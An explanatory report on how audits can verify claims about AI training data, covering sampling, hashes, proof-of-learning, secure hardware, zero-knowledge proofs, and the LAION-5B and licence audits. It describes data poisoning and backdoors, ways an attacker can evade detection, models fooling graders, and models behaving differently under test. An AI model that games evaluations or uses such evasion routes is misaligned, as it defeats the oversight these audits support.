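# Audits of AI training data: independent oversight, pipeline security and what an audit can establish

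## Training data, audits and the claims an audit can test

A dataset audit is a structured check of claims about the data used to train an AI model. The developer states what data it used, and an auditor examines the evidence and reports a conclusion to a regulator, a business customer, the public or another party. Accountants do similar work when they examine a company's private books and publish an opinion that investors can rely on.

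Demand for audits of training data exists because outsiders seldom see the data, even though it shapes what a model knows, what it can help with and whose work it reproduces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, lists training data among the subjects on which public information is limited and inconsistent. The report acknowledges that some of this secrecy protects commercial interests, but adds that it makes the systems harder for researchers and governments to study.

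### How data becomes a model

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights in three main stages: pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step.

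Pretraining uses the most data. The software feeds the model text and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more that its developers had picked to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on another 50 or 100 billion to accustom it to long documents. Before pretraining began, the developers drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens, repeating some of the better material. An auditor who asks for "the data" has to say whether that means the pool or the mix.

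Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on examples they have chosen, first questions with good answers and then pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. These collections are far smaller than the pretraining text, and other AI models often wrote part of them.

In reinforcement learning, the model gets a task, such as a maths problem or a bug to fix, and makes many attempts at it without being shown an answer. A grader scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The grader may be a program that checks the result or another AI model that applies a list of criteria. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into Olmo 3, describes two separate workloads, a generator that produces the attempts and a trainer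 that updates the model on them, with the generator taking most of the time and electricity. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning.

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats each item of training data as a record that links a task, the model's behaviour, the feedback on that behaviour and some information about where it all came from. It also counts the grader as part of the data, since a hidden prompt or scoring rule can teach the model one judge's preferences. So there is no fixed file of all the training data to inspect. The Olmo 3 release includes a file of prompts for reinforcement learning, but the model generated its attempts at them during the run, and a different starting model would have generated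 different ones. Even the choice of prompts depended on the model, because the team removed those that the model already solved too often.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Avalon-M1-Mini, a research model from the company General Reasoning, across 147 simulated settings with tasks and tools, called environments. Up to nine copies of the model worked together through a message board, in episodes that could last more than five hours. Much of what the model learned from was messages between its own copies.

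An auditor who arrives after such a run can examine only its logs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends logging each attempt with its run and step, full text, reward and the version of the reward code. An engineer may change the grader partway through a run, and without the version an auditor can't tell which code produced a given score. The log needs the full text because a model that learns to fool the grader also earns higher scores, so the scores alone would suggest that training was succeeding.

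### How an audit differs from an evaluation and an internal review

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the leading developers and define three terms. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that runs it. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party gives assurance that stated information is accurate, that applicable standards are met, or both.

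Suppose a developer says that it removed all papers on dangerous viruses before training. A dataset auditor would check whether the papers are gone, while a model evaluator would ask the finished model about dangerous viruses. Neither check can replace the other, because the model might refuse to answer even if the papers were in the data, if fine-tuning taught it to refuse. It might also answer even if they were removed, because it learned the same facts from other sources.

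An internal review may use the same techniques as an audit, but the people who carry it out answer to the developer. Zarov and colleagues, for example, checked their own training environments for ways a model could cheat its graders. They call this an audit, and they published a catalogue of what they found, including leaked reference answers and lookup tables. This is more than most developers disclose, but readers must still take the developers' word that the catalogue is complete.

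Auditors vary in how independent they are, and writers label the degrees differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes between internal auditors, external auditors hired by the organisation, and third-party auditors, such as regulators or journalists, whom the organisation does not hire. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" more broadly, to include firms that may be paid by the company they audit, and devote an appendix to the risks of that arrangement.

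### Five claims about training data

Developers make five kinds of claim about their data, covering its contents, provenance, completeness, integrity and effect. Each kind requires different evidence, and an audit can support one without testing the others.

Claims about contents describe what is in the data. Ettinger and colleagues report that they removed overlaps between one set of reinforcement-learning problems and the text from earlier training stages, so that the model could not do well on the problems from memory. To test this claim, an auditor needs both collections, software to search them and a rule for what counts as an overlap. The auditor can easily find exact copies but will have more difficulty finding problems that have been reworded or translated.

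Provenance means where the data came from and under what rights. For fine-tuning examples, it also includes which people or models wrote them. If a developer says that every scientific paper in its collection came from an open-access journal, an auditor can rarely check the claim by reading the papers, because an article's text is much the same whether the developer licensed it, crawled it or took it from a pirate library. The auditor needs download records, licences and contracts with suppliers.

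"This is all the data we used" is probably the hardest of the five claims to check, because the evidence against it would be something the auditor never received. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the general difficulty of confirming that nothing material is missing from what the company has shown. An auditor would want logs of every training run, saved intermediate versions of the model and an account of how the company used its chips. For example, the main pretraining run of the larger Olmo 3 model covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took about 9.5 days on 512 chips and then 35 days on 1,024. An auditor can calculate whether that much chip time fits that many tokens, but even a 1 per cent margin of error would leave room for 55 billion undeclared tokens. Cryptographic commitments, which fix a fingerprint of a dataset in advance, can reduce the room for undeclared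 data.

An integrity claim is a claim that nobody tampered with the data. A developer may claim, for example, that the files its training software read in week six were the same files its curators approved in week one. Matching fingerprints from the two dates would support this, as would records of who had permission to change the files. The main concern is data poisoning, in which someone adds or changes training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The attacker could be a contractor with access to the files, or a stranger who plants text on web pages that a developer later collects. The fingerprints would still match after the stranger's attack, because the planted text was already in the files the curators approved.

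Effect means what the model learned from the data. A developer might say that removing the virus papers left its model unable to give expert advice on viruses. An auditor would have to test the model to check this, but the test alone can't show that removing the papers was the cause. The cleanest evidence would be a comparison with a second model, trained in the same way but with the papers left in. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of one 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Because of these costs, auditors will usually have to rely on smaller models or indirect evidence.

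### What auditors get to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts auditors' access into four types. With black-box access, an auditor can send the system inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access to the model, so the auditor can examine its weights, observe its internal calculations and fine-tune it to test for hidden abilities. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model and its development, including source code, documentation, internal test results and training data.

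In this scheme, evaluating data requires outside-the-box access. Full access to the weights is not a substitute, because the weights are produced from the training text but do not contain a readable copy of it. Other writers classify access differently. Brundage and colleagues include training data under white-box access in their glossary, while Cen and Alur describe white-box access as typically excluding it. An announcement that a model has passed a "white-box audit" therefore does not show whether the auditor saw any training data.

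In practice, most outsiders get little access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) matches types of auditor with the access they usually get. Internal teams have white-box access and can check datasets and training pipelines. Trusted outside auditors tend to get grey-box access, while academics and civil-society groups have black-box access. Proposals to grade audits by the confidence they support, or to place evaluators inside the companies, respond to outsiders' limited access.

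*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of disclosure of training data to outside evaluators. A minimal disclosure lists details such as the topics and websites that the developer excluded. A substantial disclosure adds figures, such as the share of the data that has both peaceful and harmful uses and an estimate of how much of it the filters missed. Only a comprehensive disclosure gives the evaluator a detailed account of how the developer built the dataset and a controlled way to query it. The lists and figures are themselves claims by the developer, which the evaluator can test against the results of queries.

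### The case for testing the model itself

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields evidence about the system people will actually use. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, settings and learning algorithm, and those models may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. An auditor could therefore read every document and still not know how the system behaves. Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car. It also exposes no trade secrets, works the same way on systems with different internals, and lets the auditor try out situations that have not yet arisen. They do not think it is always enough, because querying a model cannot establish what its developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Cen and Alur also see value in audits of how companies acquire, clean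 and document their data.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the claims are considered separately. Cen and Alur have the stronger argument about effect, because finding out what a model learned requires testing the model, however closely an auditor reads the data. Their method offers almost nothing on provenance, since a document's licence can't be determined from a model's answers. It is somewhat more useful for contents, because statistical tests on a model's outputs can sometimes suggest that a particular text was in the training data.

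Models now distinguish between tests and real use more often, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This weakens Cen and Alur's 2024 argument that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Vadlamani and colleagues cite an earlier mechanical example, Volkswagen's diesel cars, which the company had engineered to do well in emissions tests.

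A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, so ordinary test questions don't reveal it. Poisoning the training data is one way to install a backdoor. Casper et al. and Charnock et al. judge black-box methods unreliable for finding backdoors, because the number of possible inputs is vast and the auditor does not know which one to try.

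### False alarms and the burden of proof

A search for poisoned training data can produce false positives. The false positive rate of a test is the share of harmless or uninvolved cases that it wrongly flags. Even a low rate can produce more flags than an auditor can review. At 1 per cent, a scan of ten million harmless documents flags 100,000.

Cen and Alur give the idea a formal setting by treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. Let $H_0$ stand for "the system complies" and $H_1$ for "it does not", and let $\hat{H}$ be the auditor's verdict. The false positive rate is then

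$$\mathrm{FPR} = P(\hat{H} = H_1 \mid H = H_0),$$

the probability of a guilty verdict on an innocent system. The true positive rate, $P(\hat{H} = H_1 \mid H = H_1)$, is the probability of catching a real breach. One standard approach is to decide how many false alarms are tolerable and then look for the test that catches the most breaches within that limit.

This setup requires a choice about which hypothesis the auditor presumes until the evidence overturns it. This is a policy choice, though it can look technical. If the auditor presumes compliance, the developer has no incentive to hand anything over, because thin evidence won't overturn the presumption. If the auditor presumes a breach, the developer has to supply enough evidence to clear itself. Cen and Alur also point out that a statistically significant result can only reject a presumption, not confirm it, so an auditor who presumes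 that a dataset is clean and finds no poison in it has not shown that it is clean. Claims of completeness are hard to test because evidence is missing, so the choice of presumption may decide the verdict before the auditor examines anything.

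## What sampling and cryptographic records can prove

When an auditor searches a dataset and finds nothing wrong, the value of that result depends on how many documents the auditor examined and whether the auditor would have noticed a bad one. The simplest search is to pick documents at random and read them.

### Random samples and targeted searches

Let $p$ be the share of documents in a collection that are bad. A document picked at random is then good with probability $1-p$. If the auditor picks $n$ documents from a very large collection, the picks are practically independent, and all of them are good with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of picking at least one bad document is therefore

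$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

A small random sample will usually include an example of a common fault. If 1 per cent of documents are bad, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one of them, whether the collection holds a million documents or a billion.

Poisoned documents can be far rarer than that. Take a training set of 260 billion tokens and assume 1,000 tokens per document, which makes 260 million documents. Suppose 250 of them are poisoned, a number that experimenters have found sufficient to plant a backdoor. Then $p$ is slightly less than one in a million, and a sample of 10,000 documents has about a 1 per cent chance of containing even one of the 250. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor needs $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

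$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx 3.1 \text{ million}.$$

Reading that many documents at a minute each would take about 26 years of full-time work. A clean sample of 10,000 supports a weaker claim. If more than about 78,000 of the 260 million documents were bad, the sample would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of including one.

The formula also holds only if the auditor recognises every bad document they read. If reviewers recognise only half of them, the required sample doubles to 6.2 million. Some poisoned data is almost impossible to recognise. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the altered pictures became more likely to label any picture containing a hat as a cat. A reviewer would have seen only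 a cat in a hat with the correct label.

In a targeted search, software can scan all 260 million documents and find every exact match for a phrase, web address or author the auditor knows to look for. Partial knowledge also helps. If the auditor learns that all 250 poisoned documents came from a group of websites that supplied one million pages, checking about 12,000 random pages from that group gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. An auditor with no such lead could use a classifier that scores documents for suspicious features, but even at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it would flag about 260,000 harmless documents, more than a thousand for each poisoned one.

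### Does working poison always leave a trace?

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) proves that if poisoning works, a statistical test can distinguish the poisoned dataset from the clean one.

Their proof concerns classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. It builds on conformal prediction, a method that produces a set of plausible labels for each input. For each possible label, the method measures how odd the input would look with that label, and drops the label if at most a small share $\epsilon$ of the examples in the dataset look at least as odd. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the set contains the correct label with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.

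Suppose an auditor builds two such sets for the same input, each from a different dataset. If the datasets are independent and each is exchangeable, the correct label is in both sets with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^2$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ this is 90.25 per cent, so the chance that the two sets have no label in common should be below 10 per cent.

A successful attack makes this rare event common. Suppose an attacker has altered training images so that the model labels anything with a small magenta square as an airliner. For a photo of a fighter jet with the square on it, the clean dataset yields a set of labels that excludes "airliner", while the poisoned dataset yields only "airliner". If this happens with many photos, chance is not a plausible explanation.

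The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack as one that drives the two sets apart in this way. It also applies only to classification and to attacks that alter existing items, so it doesn't cover text generation or attacks that add new items.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* reports experiments on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). When the researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, the attack succeeded almost every time. The test missed about 2 per cent of images that carried the trigger and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.002 per cent, the attack still succeeded 69 per cent of the time, but the test missed 48 per cent of the triggered images. An attacker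 willing to accept a less reliable backdoor therefore has a good chance of evading the test.

For most auditors, the bigger obstacle is that the test needs data known to be clean. Esfandiari and colleagues try to detect poisoning in a source that was once clean, and they don't know the minimum amount of clean data needed. An auditor of text collected from the web usually has no portion certified as clean. If the auditor uses an older crawl as the reference and it contains the same poison, the test will find no difference between the two datasets.

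Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without some assumption about the clean data or the attack, detecting a planted trigger is not a well-defined task, because the trigger is just another feature of the data. In ImageNet, for example, adding a tennis ball to a photo can make a model answer "tennis ball", although nobody planted that weakness. Their own method assumes that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the model. To illustrate how one might measure such effects, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10. They also developed an approximation that needs less computation, but it relies on the same assumption.

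### Hashes and dataset fingerprints

An auditor who has approved a fixed set of files can use a hash function, rather than statistics, to check whether anyone has changed them since. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same one.

To commit to a dataset, the developer hashes every document. Software then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until only one hash remains, called the Merkle root. The developer gives this root to the auditor, or publishes it, before training begins. If the developer later adds, removes or edits a document, the dataset will produce a different root.

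Later the auditor can ask the developer to prove that a particular document is in the dataset. The developer supplies the document and the neighbouring string at each level of pairing, and the auditor recomputes the root. A dataset of 260 million documents has 28 levels, so the developer needs to supply only 28 short strings with the document and can keep the other documents private.

Industry and government guidance already uses this idea. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends a system of signed records, originally designed to reveal tampering with photos and video, to datasets, software and models. Official guidance on the website of IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, tells organisations to ensure that nobody has tampered with their data at any point in an AI system's life, and that the data contains no malicious content. Hashes help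 only with the first requirement.

An ordinary hash shows only whether two datasets are identical. Removing a single duplicate page changes the root as thoroughly as replacing the whole dataset. *Datasig* (2025) describes a tool, built by the security company Trail of Bits, that measures partial overlap. The tool applies several hundred different hash functions to every item in a dataset and keeps the smallest value from each function. For any one function, the chance that two datasets have the same smallest value equals their overlap, defined as the number of items in both divided by the number in either. The share of matching values therefore estimates the overlap, and nobody needs to exchange the data.

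With 400 values, Trail of Bits puts the error at about 5 per cent. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the tool estimated the overlap between the full training set and half of it at 52.5 per cent, when the true figure was 50. This is accurate enough to show that two models share most of their data, but not to detect a small addition, because 250 extra documents among 260 million change the overlap by only about 0.0001 per cent.

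Neither kind of fingerprint proves that the developer trained on the fingerprinted dataset. A developer could commit to a clean dataset and then train on another one, and the root would still match the clean files. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), a paper on disclosure rules, uses "precision" for whether the developer used the disclosed data and "recall" for whether the disclosure is complete.

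*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a fuller log, which records a root for the dataset, then the documents used in each batch and a commitment to the model's weights after each step or at chosen points. The paper acknowledges that these records can be intact and traceable even if the training they describe was not carried out correctly, so someone has to check the computation as well.

### Rerunning parts of the training

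Jia and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly so that developers could prove they had done the work of training a model. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals during training, and logs the data and settings that led from each checkpoint to the next. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the logged steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Even an honest rerun will not match exactly because of low-level randomness in the hardware, so the verifier accepts any result within a chosen distance.

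That tolerance is one of the scheme's weaknesses. According to *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), several different checkpoints may fall within the accepted distance, so more than one training history may pass the test. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that the threshold must be larger than the noise of an honest rerun but much smaller than the distance between separate training runs. Other attacks exploit the developer's freedom to set up the run. A dishonest developer can pick "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished model, or construct training examples that push the weights in a chosen direction.

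*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) turned the idea into a test of data claims called proof of training data. The developer hands over a transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The protocol prevents the developer from freely choosing the starting weights and the order of the data by seeding both with a hash of all the documents and one short random number. Changing a single character in one document changes the whole order, so the developer can't tailor a document to the model's state when the model trains on it.

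The verifier then looks for signs that the model trained on the declared data in the declared order. Choi and colleagues found that language models briefly overfit to the text they have just trained on. They measure this by subtracting the model's prediction error on a training document from its average error on unseen text. The difference tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document, and then fades. A verifier who finds no peak at the expected checkpoint has reason to suspect a fake. If the verifier samples 1 per cent of the data, this test and the hash check together use about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training. If anything looks suspicious, the verifier reruns that segment of the training, which takes more computing.

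The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens and saved at 18 checkpoints. The overfitting test caught a developer who skipped some of the declared data, but it could not catch one who secretly added data, because the verifier has no copy of the extra documents to test. Large additions to a single segment caused an unusually big change in the weights, and a rerun of that segment confirmed them. A subtler addition might not cause an unusual change. If it affected one of the 18 segments and the verifier reran three at random, the chance of catching it would be one in six.

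Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not detect small additions to the data, so it cannot yet rule out a planted backdoor or a few pirated books. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, an important part of how developers now train models, because nobody can hash data that the model has yet to generate. The verifier needs access to the developer's data, weights and code, as well as hardware that can repeat parts of the training run.

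*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that does the checking during the training run. It records a compact sketch of the weights before and after every update, along with hashes of the data in the batch. After the trainer has committed to the results, the software picks about 1 per cent of updates at random and repeats them. For a model with 2 billion weights, the largest tested, this made training at most 19 per cent slower and used at most 11 per cent more memory. A verifier can also use the record to establish reliably whether a particular passage was present in the data or absent from it. The hashes match only exact sequences of tokens, so this check would miss a paraphrase.

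The method detects undeclared data that Choi and colleagues' overfitting test misses, but its strength again depends on sampling. If the verifier repeats a random 1 per cent of updates, and each repeat exposes any tampering in that update, a trainer who tampers with $k$ updates gets caught with probability $1-0.99^k$. A trainer who secretly adds 250 documents across 250 updates would be caught 92 per cent of the time. Packing them into ten updates would cut this to about 10 per cent, though the verifier could raise it by repeating more updates. Liu and Sharma found that their system caught meaningful amounts of poison almost every time, but they spread their simulated attacks evenly over the run, which makes them easiest to detect.

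It is also unclear who controls the checking software, since it runs on the trainer's own machines. In the fast version, Liu and Sharma hide the signing keys inside a scrambled program and assume that the trainer cannot forge, copy or alter it. This may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, one of their intended uses, but it is a much bigger assumption for a company with skilled engineers and billions of dollars at stake.

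### Secure hardware

A chip can provide a stronger barrier than a scrambled program. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the measurement, with a chain of keys leading back to the manufacturer. This process, called attestation, lets a remote auditor confirm which program is running before trusting its output.

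Attestation alone provides no information about the data. But if the attested program hashes each training file as it reads it and signs the list of hashes together with the final weights, an auditor can check the list against the developer's earlier commitment. This would show whether the developer used the committed files in that run, which a plain hash cannot show.

Until recently such protection was mainly available on ordinary processors, which are far too slow to train a large model. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) describes how NVIDIA has extended it to the graphics chips used for AI. On the company's Blackwell chips, it also encrypts the links between chips. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives an overhead of under 7 per cent for running a trained Llama model with 8 billion weights, and close to zero for one with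 70 billion. Training across many chips involves much more traffic between them, so the overhead may be higher.

Training a large model entirely inside a protected processor is often impractical, so *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a compromise for developers with older equipment. The protected processor holds the model's state, the source of randomness and the checking code, while fast but untrusted graphics chips do the heavy arithmetic. The protected processor then recomputes a random part of the chips' work.

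Secure hardware could in principle help with completeness too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of proposals for enforcing AI rules through chips, describes a design that would verify negative claims, such as that no undeclared training run took place, by accounting for all the computing a developer used. According to the review, building on existing commercial hardware is feasible in the near term, but more research is needed before the result could withstand a determined adversary. An auditor would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and know about every chip the developer has.

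### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust either the hardware or a third party with the data. It proves mathematically that someone carried out a computation correctly on committed inputs, and reveals nothing else about those inputs. For training, it could show that a given set of weights came from running a stated algorithm on a committed dataset, while keeping both the weights and the dataset private.

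The same technique could let a developer answer questions about the data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes an audit in which the developer computes any function of the private dataset and publishes the answer with a proof that it is correct. An auditor could learn, for example, how many documents contain a certain phrase without seeing any of them. It also notes that proofs of training generally do not hide the training process, which is often a trade secret. In *ZKPROV* (2025), an authority such as a hospital first approves a dataset, and the model's provider then attaches a proof to each answer, linking that answer to the approved data.

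Such proofs take a lot of computation to produce, because the prover has to translate every arithmetic operation into a form the proof system can handle. *zkDL* (2023) reports proving an update to a network of 10 million weights in under a second. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiles the computing resources required by other systems, including ZKAudit and Kaizen, which prove individual training steps for image classifiers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by updating only a small set of added weights in a language model.

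| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | 8-layer network, 10 million weights | One training step on 64 examples | Under 1 second |
| ZKAudit | Image classifier, 3.5 million weights | One training step | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10.1 million weights | One training step | 882 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Small set of weights added to a language model | One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds |
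| Liang and colleagues | Language model, 13 billion weights | A score on a 512-token text, with no training step | 131 seconds |

The networks and proof methods differ, so the times are not directly comparable, but they show the scale of the problem. At Kaizen's speed, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take 184 days, even if the model were a twelfth of its actual size. The larger Olmo 3 model has about 3,200 times as many weights as the network in *zkDL*, and each of its training steps covers far more data. Checking a proof takes much less computation. A laptop verified the final proof for a fine-tuning run in about 0.2 seconds.

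The 13-billion-weight figure is for proving a finished model's score, not its training. In the scheme of Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what score the model gets on it, so the developer can't swap in a different model or prepare for the text in advance. The proof is evidence about what the model does, but it doesn't establish which data produced the model. The timing is an estimate built up from tests of the model's separate operations on artificial inputs.

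Researchers disagree about how close proofs of training are to working for frontier models. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang titled their 2026 paper *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Liu and Sharma describe it as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware, and they consider most earlier proofs of training too slow to be practical.

Even a complete proof that took little compute would leave the contents of the data unexamined. A developer who unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents could produce a valid proof of having done so, and the auditor would still have to find the documents. The developer may also be the attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can follow the prescribed algorithm and still insert a backdoor by manipulating the random numbers it uses. Deriving those numbers from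 a hash of the dataset, as Choi and colleagues do for the starting weights and the order of the data, should make such manipulation much harder.

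## What inspections of open datasets have found

Anyone can inspect a published dataset without the developer's permission. Many open datasets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has archived web pages since 2008 and makes the archive available for free. Common Crawl says the archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion each month. Researchers filter the pages into collections of text, or extract links to pictures along with their captions. Auditors have found child abuse images, passports and credit cards in open datasets, as well as wrong or missing licences.

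### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, each with a caption and a few scores, such as how likely the picture is to be sexually explicit. The list doesn't include the pictures themselves, so a developer who wants to train on them runs a program that downloads them from the links. LAION, a non-profit group, built the list from Common Crawl and released it in 2022. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, trained on parts of it.

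People who worked with the list suspected that it included child sexual abuse material, but nobody had measured how much, partly because searching for such images is illegal. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) counted these images without viewing any. Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies online harm, and described the method to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

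The main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares pictures with known abuse images. It uses perceptual hashes, which change little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, unlike cryptographic hashes. Thiel submitted links, and the service fetched the pictures and checked them. By default it accepts about five queries a second, so checking the whole list of links would have taken 37 years.

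Thiel therefore started with the links that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be explicit. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view such material, checked the matches. Thiel then searched the dataset for pictures with content similar to the confirmed ones and found hundreds of thousands more to check with PhotoDNA. He also used a classifier from the child-safety group Thorn to look for abuse images not yet in any database, and compared the exact hashes in the dataset's records with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

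404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the search produced 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that some came from mainstream social media. Roughly one link in 5.8 million led to a confirmed image. A random sample of a million links would probably have contained none, so the audit depended on Thiel knowing where to look.

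Finding abuse images in a dataset does not show what a model learned from them. A model that has trained on adult sexual images and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two, so it might produce abuse images without having trained on any. Thiel acknowledged this, but thought that the abuse images in the dataset probably still had some influence.

LAION withdrew the list on 19 December 2023, the day it learned of the findings. The Observatory asked everyone who had built a training set from the list to delete or clean that set, and asked platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, as Fortune (2023) reported. Publishing a corrected list would have let anyone compare it with the old one and obtain the links to the abuse images.

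LAION (2024) removed far more links than it needed to, so that comparing its cleaned list with the original would not single out the illegal ones. The cleaned list, Re-LAION-5B, leaves out 2,236 links that matched hashes of known or suspected abuse images, along with some 65 million others that LAION's filters rated as suspicious.

LAION and Thiel disagree about how many abuse images the original list pointed to. LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound for material known to the organisations that supplied the hashes, and thinks more than half of those links were already dead. Thiel's gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what the audit found.

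LAION's own figures show why its bound can't cover all abuse images. The Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supplied about 16 million hashes, but these matched at most 1,147 links. At least 1,089 of the links LAION removed, almost half, matched only the much shorter list Thiel supplied. LAION looked for exact matches, so it would have missed a resized copy of a known image, as well as any image nobody had yet reported. Thiel's multiplier is only a guess, but the total could well be higher than 2,236.

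### Missing and incorrect licences

Auditors can't check licences with lists of hashes, so they have to trace them through documents. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024) traced the licences of all 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data. The researchers chose the collections for their popularity, so the results may not hold for obscure ones.

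For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence statement they could find on hosting sites and in papers. They looked for a licence that the creators had applied to the data itself, not just to the accompanying code. They then recorded whether it allowed commercial use, whether it required credit to the creators, and whether anyone adapting the data had to release the result on the same terms. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.

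The three main hosting sites listed no licence for 69 to 72 per cent of the datasets. Mahari and colleagues reduced this share to about 30 per cent by tracing the documents. They also report that the sites' labels were too permissive in 16 to 29 per cent of cases, depending on the site, often because a contributor had mistaken the licence on a project's code for the one on its data.

Those percentages include datasets for which a site listed no licence, although the creators had set restrictions. The problem is still serious when those datasets are excluded. Hugging Face, a popular host of datasets and models, listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use. Mahari and colleagues classed 122 of these, about a quarter, as non-commercial or for academic use only.

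Some of these classifications are debatable. OpenAI's terms forbid people to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Mahari and colleagues counted this as a non-commercial licence. People disagree about whether the terms bind someone who gets the output from a third party. The audit also accepted the creators' claims that they had a right to license the data. Many had compiled text that other people wrote on sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, so even a correctly recorded licence may not cover that text.

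The team then released the Data Provenance Explorer, a tool that summarises each dataset's creators, sources and licences, and lets developers filter by permitted use. In MIT News' *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models*, Stella Biderman, who directs the research group EleutherAI and had no part in the study, says that many proposed policies assume people can correctly identify the licences attached to data, but the audit found that they often can't.

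### Personal data in pictures and documents

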